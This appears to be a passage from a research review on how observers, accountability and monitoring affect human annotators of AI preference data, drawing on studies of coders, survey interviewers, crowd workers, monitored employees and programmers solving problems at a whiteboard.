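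| Expected audience | Attitude, thoughts written first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Attitude, attitude stated first | Complexity, attitude stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

When people wrote their thoughts first, those with a liberal audience expressed attitudes more than a point more liberal than those with a conservative audience. An unknown audience hardly changed the average attitude but produced the most complex thinking, though this still scored only about 2 on a scale that runs to 7.

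The drift towards a known audience was partly a real change of mind. People's private thoughts moved in the same direction as their stated attitudes, and controlling for those thoughts reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. Only people who had five minutes to think beforehand drifted. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that people adopt an acceptable opinion automatically, to save effort, but then the time to think should have made no difference. The researchers concluded that participants had tried to imagine the other person's perspective and ended up partly sharing it.

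Giving annotators more time may therefore not help. In the Stroop experiments, extra time let people under evaluation correct a wrong impulse, but when annotators know the observer's opinion, extra time may instead give them longer to adopt it. Choosing calm annotators does not seem to help either, since socially anxious participants were no more likely than others to drift toward the observer's opinion.

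Once people had committed themselves, accountability no longer changed their attitudes, but it made their thinking simpler, and they listed reasons why they were right. An annotation project that asks for a written reason after the annotator has chosen a label, and tells them a reviewer will read it, may therefore collect defences of the label that don't reveal how the annotator chose it. Asking for the reason before the choice might improve the judgment if the annotator doesn't know the reviewer's views.

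Annotators also build up a record of ratings that a reviewer can ask about. Someone who has marked down fifty cautious answers may find it awkward to prefer the fifty-first. Tetlock and colleagues cite a related 1979 study by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, which found that decision makers committed the most additional resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Many annotators also have insecure jobs, though they have less invested in a label than a manager has in a policy.

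There is also evidence in favour of accountability. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to justify their impression of somebody gave less weight to the evidence they saw first and were more willing to revise their view. An annotator has to read one answer before the other, so relying less on first impressions would make labels fairer, even on questions of taste.

A known audience can influence professionals as well as students. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could also lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

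### Checking the method or checking the result

A supervisor can hold an annotator accountable for the outcome, such as agreement with an approved answer, or for the process, such as reading both answers fully and applying the guidelines. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour process accountability and points out gaps in that research. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes the usual worry that outcome accountability makes people so apprehensive about evaluation that they perform worse. In the paper's forecasting tournament, however, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method.

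In 2011, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga compared process accountability with outcome accountability on judgments that combine several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the total, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on another. The researchers proposed that having to justify a method encourages people to work out a separate rule for each cue, which doesn't help when the cues interact.

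Comparing AI answers involves both sorts of judgment. A polite tone and a clear layout each make an answer a little better, whatever else is in it. Confidence, by contrast, makes a true answer more useful and a false one more dangerous. An annotator whose supervisor asks them to justify a choice against a checklist might weigh politeness and layout better but judge the ibuprofen answers no better, because which of those answers is better depends on whether the confident claims are true.

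There is no correct choice between the wedding toasts, so a supervisor can hold an annotator accountable only by comparing their choice with a colleague's, the majority's or the supervisor's own. Annotators who know whose choice theirs will be compared with have a known audience, and the sensible strategy is to predict that choice. Trained coders of behaviour have similarly adjusted their records to match those of a known checker.

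### What survey interviewers do to answers

Survey researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since an interviewer both asks the question and hears the answer. In a randomised study published in 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau surveyed recent university graduates on the web, by an automated telephone system or by a human interviewer on the telephone. The researchers could check the answers to some sensitive questions against university records. Graduates who answered on the web disclosed more, and reported more accurately, than those who spoke to a human interviewer. Results from the automated telephone system fell in between.

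This is unusually good evidence because the records show that the private answers were more accurate, not just different. It applies most directly to annotators who have something to hide. People might be embarrassed to find a racist joke funny or to prefer the chatbot that agreed with them about immigration, though few would be embarrassed to prefer one lasagne recipe to another. A red-teamer might also hesitate to type a sexual request in front of a colleague.

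Eckman and colleagues argue that labelling resembles answering a survey closely enough for AI researchers to borrow from survey research. They describe four steps in answering a question. A respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and fits the judgment to the available options. At the last step, the respondent may also change a true answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. An observer could interfere with any of these steps, but self-censorship happens at the last one, after the annotator has decided which answer is better.

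They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas labellers usually judge something else, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. Preference annotation is closer to an opinion survey, because it asks which response is more helpful. Interviewers influence answers about opinions more than answers about facts. People often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot, so the interviewer's tone or appearance can affect it. This fits the instability that researchers have found in preference datasets.

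Eckman and colleagues also describe a simple model of interviewer effects, in which each interviewer shifts the answers slightly and these shifts vary around zero. With many interviewers the shifts cancel out, but with few they can bias the result, so survey organisations try to prevent any one interviewer from collecting too much of the data.

The model also applies to people who watch annotators. Suppose individual observers shift the share choosing answer A by amounts with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A project with one observer would typically be off by about five points. With 25 observers, each watching an equal share of the work, the typical error would fall to about one point, but only if the shifts average to zero. If all 25 observers work for the developer and hope that the new model wins, adding more observers like them would not remove their shared influence.

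### Predictions for preference labels

These experiments suggest that observers could affect preference labels by increasing the influence of surface cues, making ratings more extreme, or moving labels towards the observer's opinion. The three effects have different causes and should show up on different items.

Platania and Moran's result suggests that annotators will rely more on the surface cues they habitually use, such as length, when other people are present. Suppose that annotators working alone give the longer answer a bonus of 0.4 points, and that the presence of others doubles it. If the annotators see no difference in quality, they will choose the longer answer 69% of the time instead of 60%. If they see that the shorter answer is three points better, they will choose the longer one 10% of the time instead of 7%. The effect is therefore largest when annotators cannot judge quality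 for themselves, so this prediction depends more on difficulty than the others do.

An observer's effect also depends on how widely annotators share a habit such as favouring long answers. If half of them favour long answers and half favour short ones, an observer's presence makes them disagree more but leaves the share choosing long answers at 50%. An observer who asks for reasons might instead weaken the habit. Tetlock's findings suggest that annotators will consider more than length if they know in advance that they must justify their choices and cannot guess what the observer thinks. That should help most when they have some way to check the answers. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know" when given the option, so annotators who can't check an answer will probably guess anyway.

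The result of Thomas and colleagues implies that people would give more extreme ratings with an observer present. This effect should depend on the strength of the first impression rather than on difficulty. A confident answer about an obscure tax rule may make a strong impression on someone who can't check it, while a choice between two easy recipes may make none. A plain preference label would hide the effect, because it doesn't record whether the rater thought A was slightly better or far better. The effect would appear where people rate on a scale, as Anthropic's red-teamers did when they scored attacks from 0 to 4. If a developer counted only the 4s as successes, an observer's presence could raise the count without any change in the attacks. The evidence here is the weakest of the three, given the other explanation for the original result. An observer who demands reasons may also push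 ratings back towards the middle.

Drift towards the observer's opinion has the best support, from students, advertising professionals and, less clearly, the labellers in the 2020 summarisation project. It occurs only when annotators can guess that opinion, but it can occur even on easy items. An annotator who can easily tell which of two wedding toasts is funnier can still choose the other because a researcher plainly prefers it. The drift is smaller when one answer seems much better than the other. A pull of half a point turns an even split into 62 to 38, but it lowers the share choosing an answer with a three-point lead only from 95% to 92%.

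Drift should also reverse when the observer's opinion does. If the developer of the sentimental chatbot sits in on Monday and the developer of the funny one on Tuesday, drift would shift the labels toward the sentimental toasts on Monday and the funny ones on Tuesday. This distinguishes drift from a habit of choosing the longer toast, which would shift the labels the same way on both days.

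## Experiments on coders and crowd workers who knew they were being checked

Naming ink colours and tying on a lab coat have little in common with a day of annotation. Coding comes closer. Child psychologists in the 1970s employed coders, who had learned to record family behaviour in fixed categories. Several research teams tested whether these coders were as accurate on ordinary days as on days when they expected a check. Like annotators, coders did repetitive work for pay and followed a written manual. (Psychologists of the time called coders "observers", which is confusing here because the coders were the people under observation.)

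### The coder's task

In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) had 18 students at the University of Wisconsin code behaviour from an hour of videotape showing three mothers and their four children in a suburban living room. The students coded five of the people in each five-minute segment. They kept a running account of what each person did, using 19 categories, and of how others reacted, using seven more. An earlier version of the code had categories such as "hug", "cry" and "yell" for behaviour, and "praise" and "disapproval" for reactions.

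An experimenter then compared the coder's sheet with a standard, entry by entry. Two of the three experimenters had prepared this standard by coding each segment separately, then replaying the tape wherever they disagreed until they settled on one version. A coder who matched the standard on 14 entries and made 6 errors scored 70% agreement.

Coding has an approved answer for every item, which preference annotation often lacks. Coders also have less time to think, because the tape keeps running.

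### When coders thought the checks had ended

Research teams commonly tested coders during training and then let them work unchecked, assuming that coders who had proved accurate would stay accurate. Reid (1970) tested this assumption in *Reliability assessment of observation data*. The coders had a median of six hours' training on a code with 33 categories. After training, they believed that nobody could check their accuracy, but Reid continued to check it. Agreement with the standard fell for every coder between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks, by an average of 25 percentage points.

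The fall could be much larger. *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* (Reid and DeMaster, 1972) describes two small pilot studies with live children. In one, two student assistants recorded preschoolers at play and agreed with each other 82% of the time by the last day of training. The researchers then told them that they would watch different children from then on, so there would be no objective way to check their accuracy. In fact, both watched the same child for the last three observations of each day. Agreement fell to 27% on the first day and stayed between 23% and 42% on the next nine. Because the study had only one pair, a single careless coder could have produced a drop this large.

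In the other pilot, two pairs of coders knew that checks would continue but would always be announced. Their agreement fell four points on the first unchecked day and ten more on the second. It ranged from 57% to 66% on unchecked days, but reached 76% and 72% on the two days with an announced check. All four coders were taking a psychology course, and one day the lecture happened to cover Reid's 1970 deception at length. DeMaster, the teaching assistant, noticed that they looked quite surprised. That afternoon their agreement was close to the level they had reached in training, but by the next day it had dropped again.

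Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, studied coders who used a simpler code, with only nine categories, and had at least three months of training and practice. According to Taplin and Reid, these coders' agreement fell even further than that of Reid's beginners.

### Three checking regimes

If coders get careless when nobody checks their work, an obvious remedy is to tell them that it might be checked. Taplin and Reid tested this by randomly assigning the 18 coders to three regimes, six to each. All 18 had first trained until they averaged at least 70% agreement two days in a row. Six other students never mastered the code and left the study.

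After training, the no-check group heard that nobody would monitor their work. The random-check group heard that an experimenter would later pick about 20% of their sheets at random and compare them with a standard. The spot-check group heard that the experimenter would check them only on announced days, which were the third and sixth of the seven sessions that followed. On those days the group wrote "to be checked" at the top of every sheet. The experimenters actually scored everybody's work in every session.

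Average agreement fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% in the first session afterwards, and the drop appeared in all three groups. Agreement then stayed fairly level in the two groups without announced checks. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, although Taplin and Reid had expected random checks to reduce or prevent the drop. With six coders in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

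The spot-check group agreed with the standard significantly more on the two days of announced checks than on the days before and after. The other two groups showed no such rise.

The failure of the random checks may be the more useful result for annotation. Coders in that group knew that each sheet had a one-in-five chance of being checked later, with no stated consequence. Many annotators are in a similar position when software records their work and someone may later look at it. A coder who has just written "to be checked" on a sheet is more like an annotator with a supervisor on the call. If these results carry over to annotation, a supervisor's presence should change annotators' work much more than recording does.

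### What caused the drop

The end of checking may not explain the whole 16-point fall, because coaching and feedback stopped the same day, when training ended. During training, the experimenter coached the coder through two of the five people in each segment, stopping the tape at difficult passages. At the end of the session, the coder also learned how well she had done on the other three.

The rule for ending training also exaggerates the fall. Coders finished training after two good days in a row, and because accuracy varies from day to day, some of those days were good by luck. We should therefore expect somewhat lower scores afterward even if nothing else changes.

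The tape may have become harder to code as it went on, since everyone saw the segments in the order of filming. Taplin and Reid measured the complexity of each segment by dividing the number of different codes in the standard by the total number of entries. A coder can use the same code repeatedly for a child playing quietly for five minutes, but needs many different codes for a quarrel. Complexity and agreement had a correlation of -0.52, so coders tended to do worse on the more varied segments. Skindrud had similarly found correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 in 1972 between coders' agreement and how repetitive the behaviour was. Taplin and Reid suggest that some coders may have reached 70% on easy material without mastering the code.

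None of these explanations accounts for the announced days. Coders got no feedback on those days either, because the experimenter had said that scoring would wait until the end of the study. The segments were probably not unusually easy, since the other two groups did not improve. The difference was that the coders knew somebody would check that day's sheets. The result comes from only six people and a one-tailed test, but it is the study's cleanest evidence that expecting a check improves accuracy.

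The experimenter stayed in the room to run the tape recorder during every session, whether or not the coder expected a check, so mere presence was constant and only the prospect of evaluation varied. In Cottrell's terms, the experiment bears on evaluation apprehension. It doesn't show what would have happened without the experimenter in the room.

Wells, McMahon and colleagues (1980), in *Effect of a reliability observer on the frequency of positive parent behavior*, sent a second coder to check the regular coder's work in the homes of 30 families, on the third visit for half of them and on the fourth for the other half. The regular coder recorded more maternal attention to the child when the second coder was present. The regular coder may have noticed more with a checker in the room, or mothers may have paid more attention to their children in front of two visitors. Researchers who watch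 annotators do not face this ambiguity, because the two answers an annotator compares stay the same whoever is in the room.

### Agreeing with the checker

Coders who score better when checked may be recording behaviour more accurately, or only more as the checker would. Most of these studies used only one standard, so their results could fit either explanation. Romanczyk and colleagues addressed this by having two assessors check the same coders at the same time, each using a slightly different version of the code. During announced checks, the coders knew about only one of the assessors.

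The coders consistently agreed more with the assessor they knew about than with the other one, so they had shifted their criteria towards that assessor's. But their agreement with both assessors was substantially lower when they did not know about any check, so an announced check also made them more accurate by either assessor's criteria.

To see what this could mean for preference labels, suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Sam, agree on 80 of 100 comparisons. On the other 20, Ruth prefers the more cautious answer and Sam the more direct one.

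| | Annotators expect no check | Annotators know that Ruth will check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 agreed comparisons | 64 | 72 |
| Ruth's choice on the 20 disputed ones | 10 | 15 |
| Total agreement with Ruth | 74 | 87 |
| Total agreement with Sam | 74 | 77 |

A developer with only Ruth's scores would see accuracy rise by 13 points. Eight of those points reflect better work, and five reflect deference to Ruth's preference for caution. A reward model trained on these labels would also learn that preference.

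The same problem affects another of Taplin and Reid's findings. One of their three experimenters was a professor and the other two were graduate students, and the professor's coders agreed with the standard less than the students' coders did. Taplin and Reid suggest that the professor, who had run the original study of the problem, somehow let coders know that he expected them to get worse. But the two graduate students had written the standard, so their coders may have agreed with it more because they learned the job from the people who had set the answers. The study also had only one professor, so the effect of his status can't be separated from the effect of anything else about him.

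Coders can drift towards one another as well as towards a superior. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* describes an experiment with pairs of coders. Pairs told how well they matched both each other and the standard kept improving on both measures. Pairs given no feedback declined on both. Pairs told only how well they matched each other came to agree more with their partner and less with the standard. Annotation projects that tell annotators how well they agree with one another risk the same result, particularly where there is no verified answer to check their labels against.

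Checks also do not seem to prevent coders' beliefs about the material from affecting their coding. *Field evaluation of observer bias under covert and overt monitoring* reports on seven women who coded the behaviour of families at home. Five knew which families were in a therapy programme and two did not. When monitoring was announced, the informed coders recorded more deviant behaviour than the uninformed ones, even in normal families. A comparison of five people with two is weak evidence, and the two groups may already have differed.

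When Romanczyk and colleagues' coders did not know they were being checked, they consistently recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor did. A plausible reason is that inattentive coders miss behaviour more often than they record behaviour that did not happen. People who read red-teaming conversations for harmful replies have a similar task, and could likewise miss more harmful replies than they wrongly flag. Labels from unobserved people are therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring how much an observer distorts them.

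### Coders who stayed accurate

In *Coding of interactions*, Fagot and Hagan (1986) set out to prevent the decline. They gave eight coders 150 hours of training (the median in Reid's study was six) and had them record young children's interactions on automated data collectors. After training, the coders met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases, get feedback and refine the procedures. Fagot and Hagan found no decline in agreement when checks were hidden rather than announced, even though the code was complex.

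This result is encouraging, but without a comparison group, the effect of the long training cannot be separated from that of the weekly meetings. The meetings may also have kept the coders feeling that someone was paying attention to their work, in which case they never felt unobserved as Reid's coders did. With only eight coders, the study could also have missed a modest decline.

The psychologist Alan Kazdin reviewed this literature in 1977, in *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment*. He listed coders' awareness of a check as one source of misleading agreement scores, along with gradual drift, complex codes, and the expectations and feedback that coders get from researchers. He was concerned about published agreement scores because researchers usually measured agreement during announced checks and then applied the result to all their data. Annotation projects face the same problem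 if annotators can recognise the test items, which is one reason to hide them.

### Crowd workers and visible test questions

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people online for small tasks, many of them annotation, and those who commission the work rarely meet the workers. Workers may instead learn from test questions mixed into a job that somebody is checking their answers.

In *Effect of being observed on the reliability of responses*, Naderi, Wechsung and Möller (2015) compared two separate crowdsourcing studies. Both included a hidden consistency check, and one added a check that workers could notice. Answers were more consistent in the study with the noticeable check. The researchers assume that workers did better because they knew they were being observed, and they list social facilitation among the paper's keywords. But the studies may have differed in other ways, and consistent answers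 can still be inaccurate.

A larger experiment by the same group, *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments* (Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues, 2015), is more informative. In it, 179 workers on a German platform rated the sound quality of recorded speech from 1 to 5. The platform assigned each worker to one of four groups, one of which had no test questions. In the second group, a voice interrupted one clip per job, explained that the team wanted people to work conscientiously, and asked the worker to select a particular answer. The other two groups had to identify animal sounds in a clip, either straight away or from memory at the end of the job. The researchers compared all the ratings with existing laboratory ratings of the same 200 clips.

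| Test question | Correlation with laboratory ratings | Typical gap from laboratory ratings, in points | Types of distortion (of 50) where the margins of error overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.426 | 27 |
| Spoken reminder | 0.909 | 0.375 | 35 |
| Animal sound, named at once | 0.897 | 0.411 | 30 |
| Animal sound, from memory | 0.909 | 0.390 | 30 |

Every kind of test question moved the ratings slightly closer to the laboratory's, and the spoken reminder did best overall, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Naderi and colleagues report that 35 overlaps are significantly more than 27 (p = 0.023), but their calculation treats the 27 as a fixed benchmark with no sampling error. An ordinary comparison of 35 out of 50 with 27 out of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.10. Deutsche Telekom's *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017), a later account of the same experiment,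 mentions that workers in the group without tests did not finish all the ratings in time, which would make that group's averages noisier. The researchers also discarded answers from jobs in which the worker failed the test. This hardly matters for the spoken reminder, where they discarded two responses, but they discarded 46 for the memory test, so its good result may be partly due to those exclusions.

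Naderi and colleagues also doubt that being checked is the whole explanation. They think the spoken reminder worked because it told workers that their answers were valuable. The laboratory ratings also came from people who were supervised. If supervision changes how people rate sound, closer agreement with the laboratory may partly mean that workers who felt watched rated more like the supervised participants.

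In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied a task in which some items need far more work than others. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform drew a box around every face in a photograph, which contained one to fourteen faces. Accuracy was the average overlap between the workers' boxes and the correct ones, scored from 0 to 100, with 0 for a missed face. It fell steadily as the number of faces rose.

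The researchers tried several remedies, including pay in proportion to the number of faces and splitting the photographs into smaller jobs. Only test questions with feedback helped. Workers learned that a photograph was a test only after submitting it, when they saw the correct boxes and their score. This raised average accuracy from 73.7 to 75.5. In a stricter version, workers also saw their running score, earned bonuses for good work and were blocked if they kept failing. Accuracy rose to 79.3, with most of the further gain on the photographs with the most faces.

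A photograph with fourteen faces is laborious rather than difficult, so this result does not contradict the idea that observation hurts performance on hard items. Any worker can recognise a face and see whether the box fits, so extra effort helps, as Harkins's mere-effort account would predict. Hettiachchi and colleagues distinguish effort from complexity for this reason.

Their design also mixes checking with teaching, money and the removal of poor workers. The best clue that checking matters on its own comes from the timing of the tests. Accuracy held steady when tests kept appearing, but when they all came at the start, it declined as workers went on, just as it did with no tests. However, regular tests also taught workers regularly, and many workers left after a few photographs once they met the tests, so those who stayed may have been more careful.

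The choice of test questions can also influence workers' answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of examples for training or feedback biased workers' later judgments. The test questions are the best guide to what the checker wants for a crowd worker who never meets a supervisor.

### Why complex codes did not reverse the effect

Coders did not improve in any of these studies when they thought the checks had stopped. They got worse with 33, 26 and nine categories, and the best outcome was no change. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which an observer lowers the quality of feedback whenever the task is complicated, because coders should then have improved when they thought nobody was checking.

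This evidence counts less against Zajonc. His rule predicts that an audience will help a coder who usually gives the right response, as one trained to 70% or 80% agreement does. It predicts harm only on the passages that still confuse her, and nobody reported results for those separately. Taplin and Reid could have done so, since they knew the complexity of each segment and which sessions had announced checks, but they published only the overall correlation. With six coders and two days of announced checks, a finer comparison would probably have been too noisy to be conclusive.

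Much of the improvement in these studies may have come simply from stopping people from cutting corners. Laboratory experiments on audiences mostly miss this effect, because a student who spends twenty minutes on an unfamiliar puzzle has little reason to slack off, even when alone. The temptation is much stronger for someone who codes videotapes for twelve days or labels photographs at four cents a face. An observer could also keep annotators from cutting corners, which would offset some or all of the harm that an audience does on hard items.

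The mere-effort account implies that being checked should help most where extra effort can uncover the right answer. A coder can try to recall the manual, and a worker drawing boxes can look at the photograph again, but an annotator without a drug reference cannot check the two ibuprofen answers. If that annotator also knows that the supervisor likes confident, detailed replies, the easiest way to do well on the check is to choose the long, wrong answer.

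## Studies of monitored workers, watched programmers and creative tasks

The coders knew about an announced check for only a day at a time, while many employees work under electronic monitoring for years. Software logs what they type, call centres record their conversations, and hospitals track where nurses go. Studies of these workers are the closest evidence on how long-term logging might affect annotators. They suggest that logging makes people somewhat more stressed but leaves their average performance about the same. Studies of people solving a hard problem in front of a live observer report much larger effects.

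### Electronic monitoring at work

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a working paper, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people and reported effects as correlations. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.10 means their averages differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. After a correction for imprecise measurement, monitoring correlated at 0.11 with how well people did their core job tasks (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19) and at 0.19 with stress (0.15 to 0.23). Its correlation with a broader measure of performance, which also covered learning and behaviour outside the core tasks, was 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

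A later version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), published in Personnel Psychology, drew on 94 samples. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, while stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. The two versions differ less than they seem to, because the working paper's broad estimate was already compatible with no effect. Its estimate for core tasks had a lower limit of just 0.03, so the 21 additional samples could easily explain the different conclusions.

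*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance. The team had predicted that monitoring would improve performance. Monitored employees were slightly more stressed (0.11), slightly less satisfied (−0.10) and slightly more likely to do things like loaf or waste their employer's resources (0.09). The two teams drew on much the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

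Although the average effect on core tasks in the 2020 paper is near zero, the effect in most settings could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.12 to 0.26. Some of that spread may reflect the employer's stated purpose. The correlation was 0.20 when monitoring served safety or record-keeping, 0.08 when it served appraisal, and −0.05 when the employer gave no reason. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so the ranking is tentative. Stress hardly varied with purpose. These figures suggest that a developer who logs annotators' screens without saying why would add to their stress and probably not improve their work much.

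What people think is being measured also affects how they work. In *Effects of supervisory monitoring on productivity and quality of performance*, Brewer and Ridgway gave people two tasks and monitored one or both. When monitoring appeared to focus on quantity, people produced more on the monitored task, but the quantity and quality of their work on the other task fell. Monitoring also lowered a combined score for quantity and quality, which Brewer and Ridgway attributed to a change in how people traded accuracy for speed. Annotation software can count comparisons per hour far more easily than it can detect whether somebody read both answers to the end, and an annotator who suspects that the log is used to count output has a reason to skim.

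The findings are more encouraging for monotonous work than for hard work. *The Invisible Eye?* reports that call-centre employees handled calls better when they were assessed more often, although they may also have received feedback more often. In *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2017), people doing a task that required sustained attention responded faster and raised fewer false alarms with a supervisor present. A follow-up, *Facilitating Sustained Attention* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2018), found fewer false alarms when an observer was evaluating the work, but no significant improvement when the observer was merely present. If a reviewer checking red-teaming conversations for harmful replies raises fewer false alarms, the reviewer may have become better at distinguishing harmful replies from harmless ones, or only more reluctant to flag doubtful ones.

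### Monitoring on easy and hard tasks

Siegel and colleagues mention a 1995 experiment by Aiello and Kolb among those that found no improvement under monitoring, but that overall result combined two opposite ones. In a computer data-entry task, monitored participants keyed more entries than unmonitored ones if they were highly skilled, and fewer if they were less skilled. Zajonc predicted this pattern. Neither meta-analysis could have detected it, because both sorted studies by features such as purpose, setting or feedback, and not by how hard people found the work.

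Several other experiments bear on the same prediction. Davidson and Henderson (2000), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring*, had 48 students solve easy and hard anagrams with and without monitoring. An on-screen icon showed when the monitoring was on. Aiello and Svec (1993) used only hard anagrams and compared people working alone with people monitored by a supervisor or a computer. Griffith (1993), in *Monitoring and Performance*, hired 42 women for simple data entry. In the largest experiment, Rubenstein (2016), in *Computer Monitoring in the Workplace*, randomly assigned 180 students to work unobserved, with a supervisor sitting behind them, or with the supervisor following their screen from elsewhere. The students judged whether arithmetical statements were true.

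| Experiment | Task | Effect on easy items or skilled people | Effect on hard items or less skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiello and Kolb | Data entry | More entries | Fewer entries |
| Davidson and Henderson | Anagrams | Better | Worse |
| Aiello and Svec | Anagrams | Not tested | Worse |
| Griffith | Data entry | No significant difference under computer monitoring, mixed results with a supervisor | Not tested |
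| Rubenstein | Arithmetic | No difference | No difference |

The predicted interaction therefore appears in two of the three experiments that could have shown it, but not in the largest. A small sample is unlikely to explain Rubenstein's null result, but her hard problems were not very hard. Students got 88.6% of them right, compared with 91.5% of the easy ones, though the hard problems took them 11.8 seconds instead of 3.3. Zajonc's theory doesn't predict that observation will impair people who are right nearly nine times in ten. The computer also told every student after every problem whether the answer was right, so even the unobserved group had their work evaluated.

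Observation did change how Rubenstein's students felt. When asked to describe the experience, 32% of students with a supervisor in the room mentioned discomfort such as nervousness or stress, compared with 2% of unobserved students. In Davidson and Henderson's experiment, monitoring improved students' mood while they solved easy anagrams, but worsened their mood and increased their stress while they solved hard ones. An annotator's complaints about a supervisor, or lack of complaints, are therefore weak evidence of whether the labels have suffered.

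Aiello and Kolb's participants all did the same task and differed only in skill. If their result carries over to annotation, a developer who watches new annotators closely and leaves experienced ones alone would slow the new ones down and miss a gain in speed from the experienced ones. This may not apply when the supervisor also teaches the newcomers. The pattern is not dependable, however. A small pinball experiment found the reverse, with skilled players scoring lower and weaker players scoring higher when an observer was present.

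### Programmers at a whiteboard

Data entry and anagrams take seconds per item. Making a difficult comparison or planning an attack on an AI system is more like solving a problem that takes a quarter of an hour and has several possible solutions. *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues, 2020) used a problem of this kind from software companies' job interviews. The candidate must write a program that finds the longest stretch of a string without a repeated letter, such as "abc" in "abcabcbb".

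The researchers randomly assigned 48 computer science students to work at a whiteboard in private or in public. The 22 students in the private condition worked in a closed room after the experimenter had left. The 26 in the public condition worked with the experimenter nearby and had to explain their thinking aloud. The experimenter did not interrupt, and answered questions with phrases such as "Complete to the best of your ability". Everybody had up to 30 minutes and wore eye-tracking glasses that recorded sound and video, so even the private group knew that somebody could review their work later. This makes the comparison more useful for annotation, where the realistic alternative to a live observer is usually a log.

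Fourteen of the 22 students solved the problem in private, compared with 10 of the 26 in public. The paper's abstract reports that being watched cut performance by more than half, based on the median score on three test cases, which was 3 in private and 1 in public. The median exaggerates the difference here because most students passed either all the test cases or very few, so it jumps when the share who pass everything crosses 50%. Behroozi's *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process* also reports the average score, which fell from 2.29 to 1.58, or by about 31%.

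The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. The reported p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test on the same scores gives about 0.08. The difference is 0.57 standard deviations, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 1.2. Observation probably did some harm, but the experiment can't show whether it was slight or severe.

All four women in the private condition solved the problem, and none of the five who finished in public did. Two other women had withdrawn from the study. Chris Parnin, one of the researchers, said in NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills* that firm conclusions would require a larger sample.

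The students' behaviour may be more informative than their scores. Those who worked in public rated their frustration and stress at 11 on a 21-point scale, compared with 7 in private, but did not rate the task as more mentally demanding. Several of them had trouble at the start, and one reported going blank on seeing the problem. Students in private more often traced an example through their program line by line to see what it would produce. Many of those who failed in public never did this, even though they tended to finish early.

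This is a problem for an optimistic reading of Harkins's mere-effort account, because these students did worse even though they had three worked examples to test their programs against and plenty of time to correct mistakes. Perhaps they cared more about looking quick than about being right. One student worried that pausing would make a bad impression. Harkins could also reply that an example can show that a program is wrong but not how to fix it, which would make the task more like the "note, river, blood" puzzle than like naming ink colours. Either way, a watched annotator who is given a drug reference may not open it.

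### Was it the watching or the talking?

Some or all of the harm could have come from talking rather than from being watched, because only the public group had to talk. Speaking takes up attention that a hard problem needs, and several students complained about having to think, talk and write code at once. Behroozi cites research in which thinking aloud during a task increased errors.

A follow-up, *Asynchronous Technical Interviews* (Behroozi, Parnin and Brown, 2022), added a group of 24 graduate students who solved a problem alone while recording their screens and explaining their thinking aloud. The researchers compared them with the 24 students from the public condition who had finished in time. The table shows all three groups, with students who ran out of time counted as failures.

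| | Alone, no need to talk | Alone, talking | Watched, talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Glasses | Screen and voice | Glasses |
| Workplace | Whiteboard | Online code editor | Whiteboard |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Problem | Longest stretch | One of four others | Longest stretch |
| Solved completely | 14 of 22 (64%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |
| Average share of tests passed, finishers only | 76% | 79% | 53% |

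In the last row, being watched seems to have caused the harm, since people who talked alone passed as many tests as people who worked alone without having to talk, and far more than people who talked in front of somebody. In the row above it, however, talking and being watched might each account for about half of the harm.

The complete solutions are probably the better guide, because the tests were not equally demanding. Fourteen of the 24 students who recorded themselves had problems with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the brackets in a string match up. A program that always answered "yes" would pass half of those tests, but a faulty program seldom returns the right answer when the problem asks for a stretch of letters. That may be why nobody in the recorded group scored zero, while seven of the watched students did.

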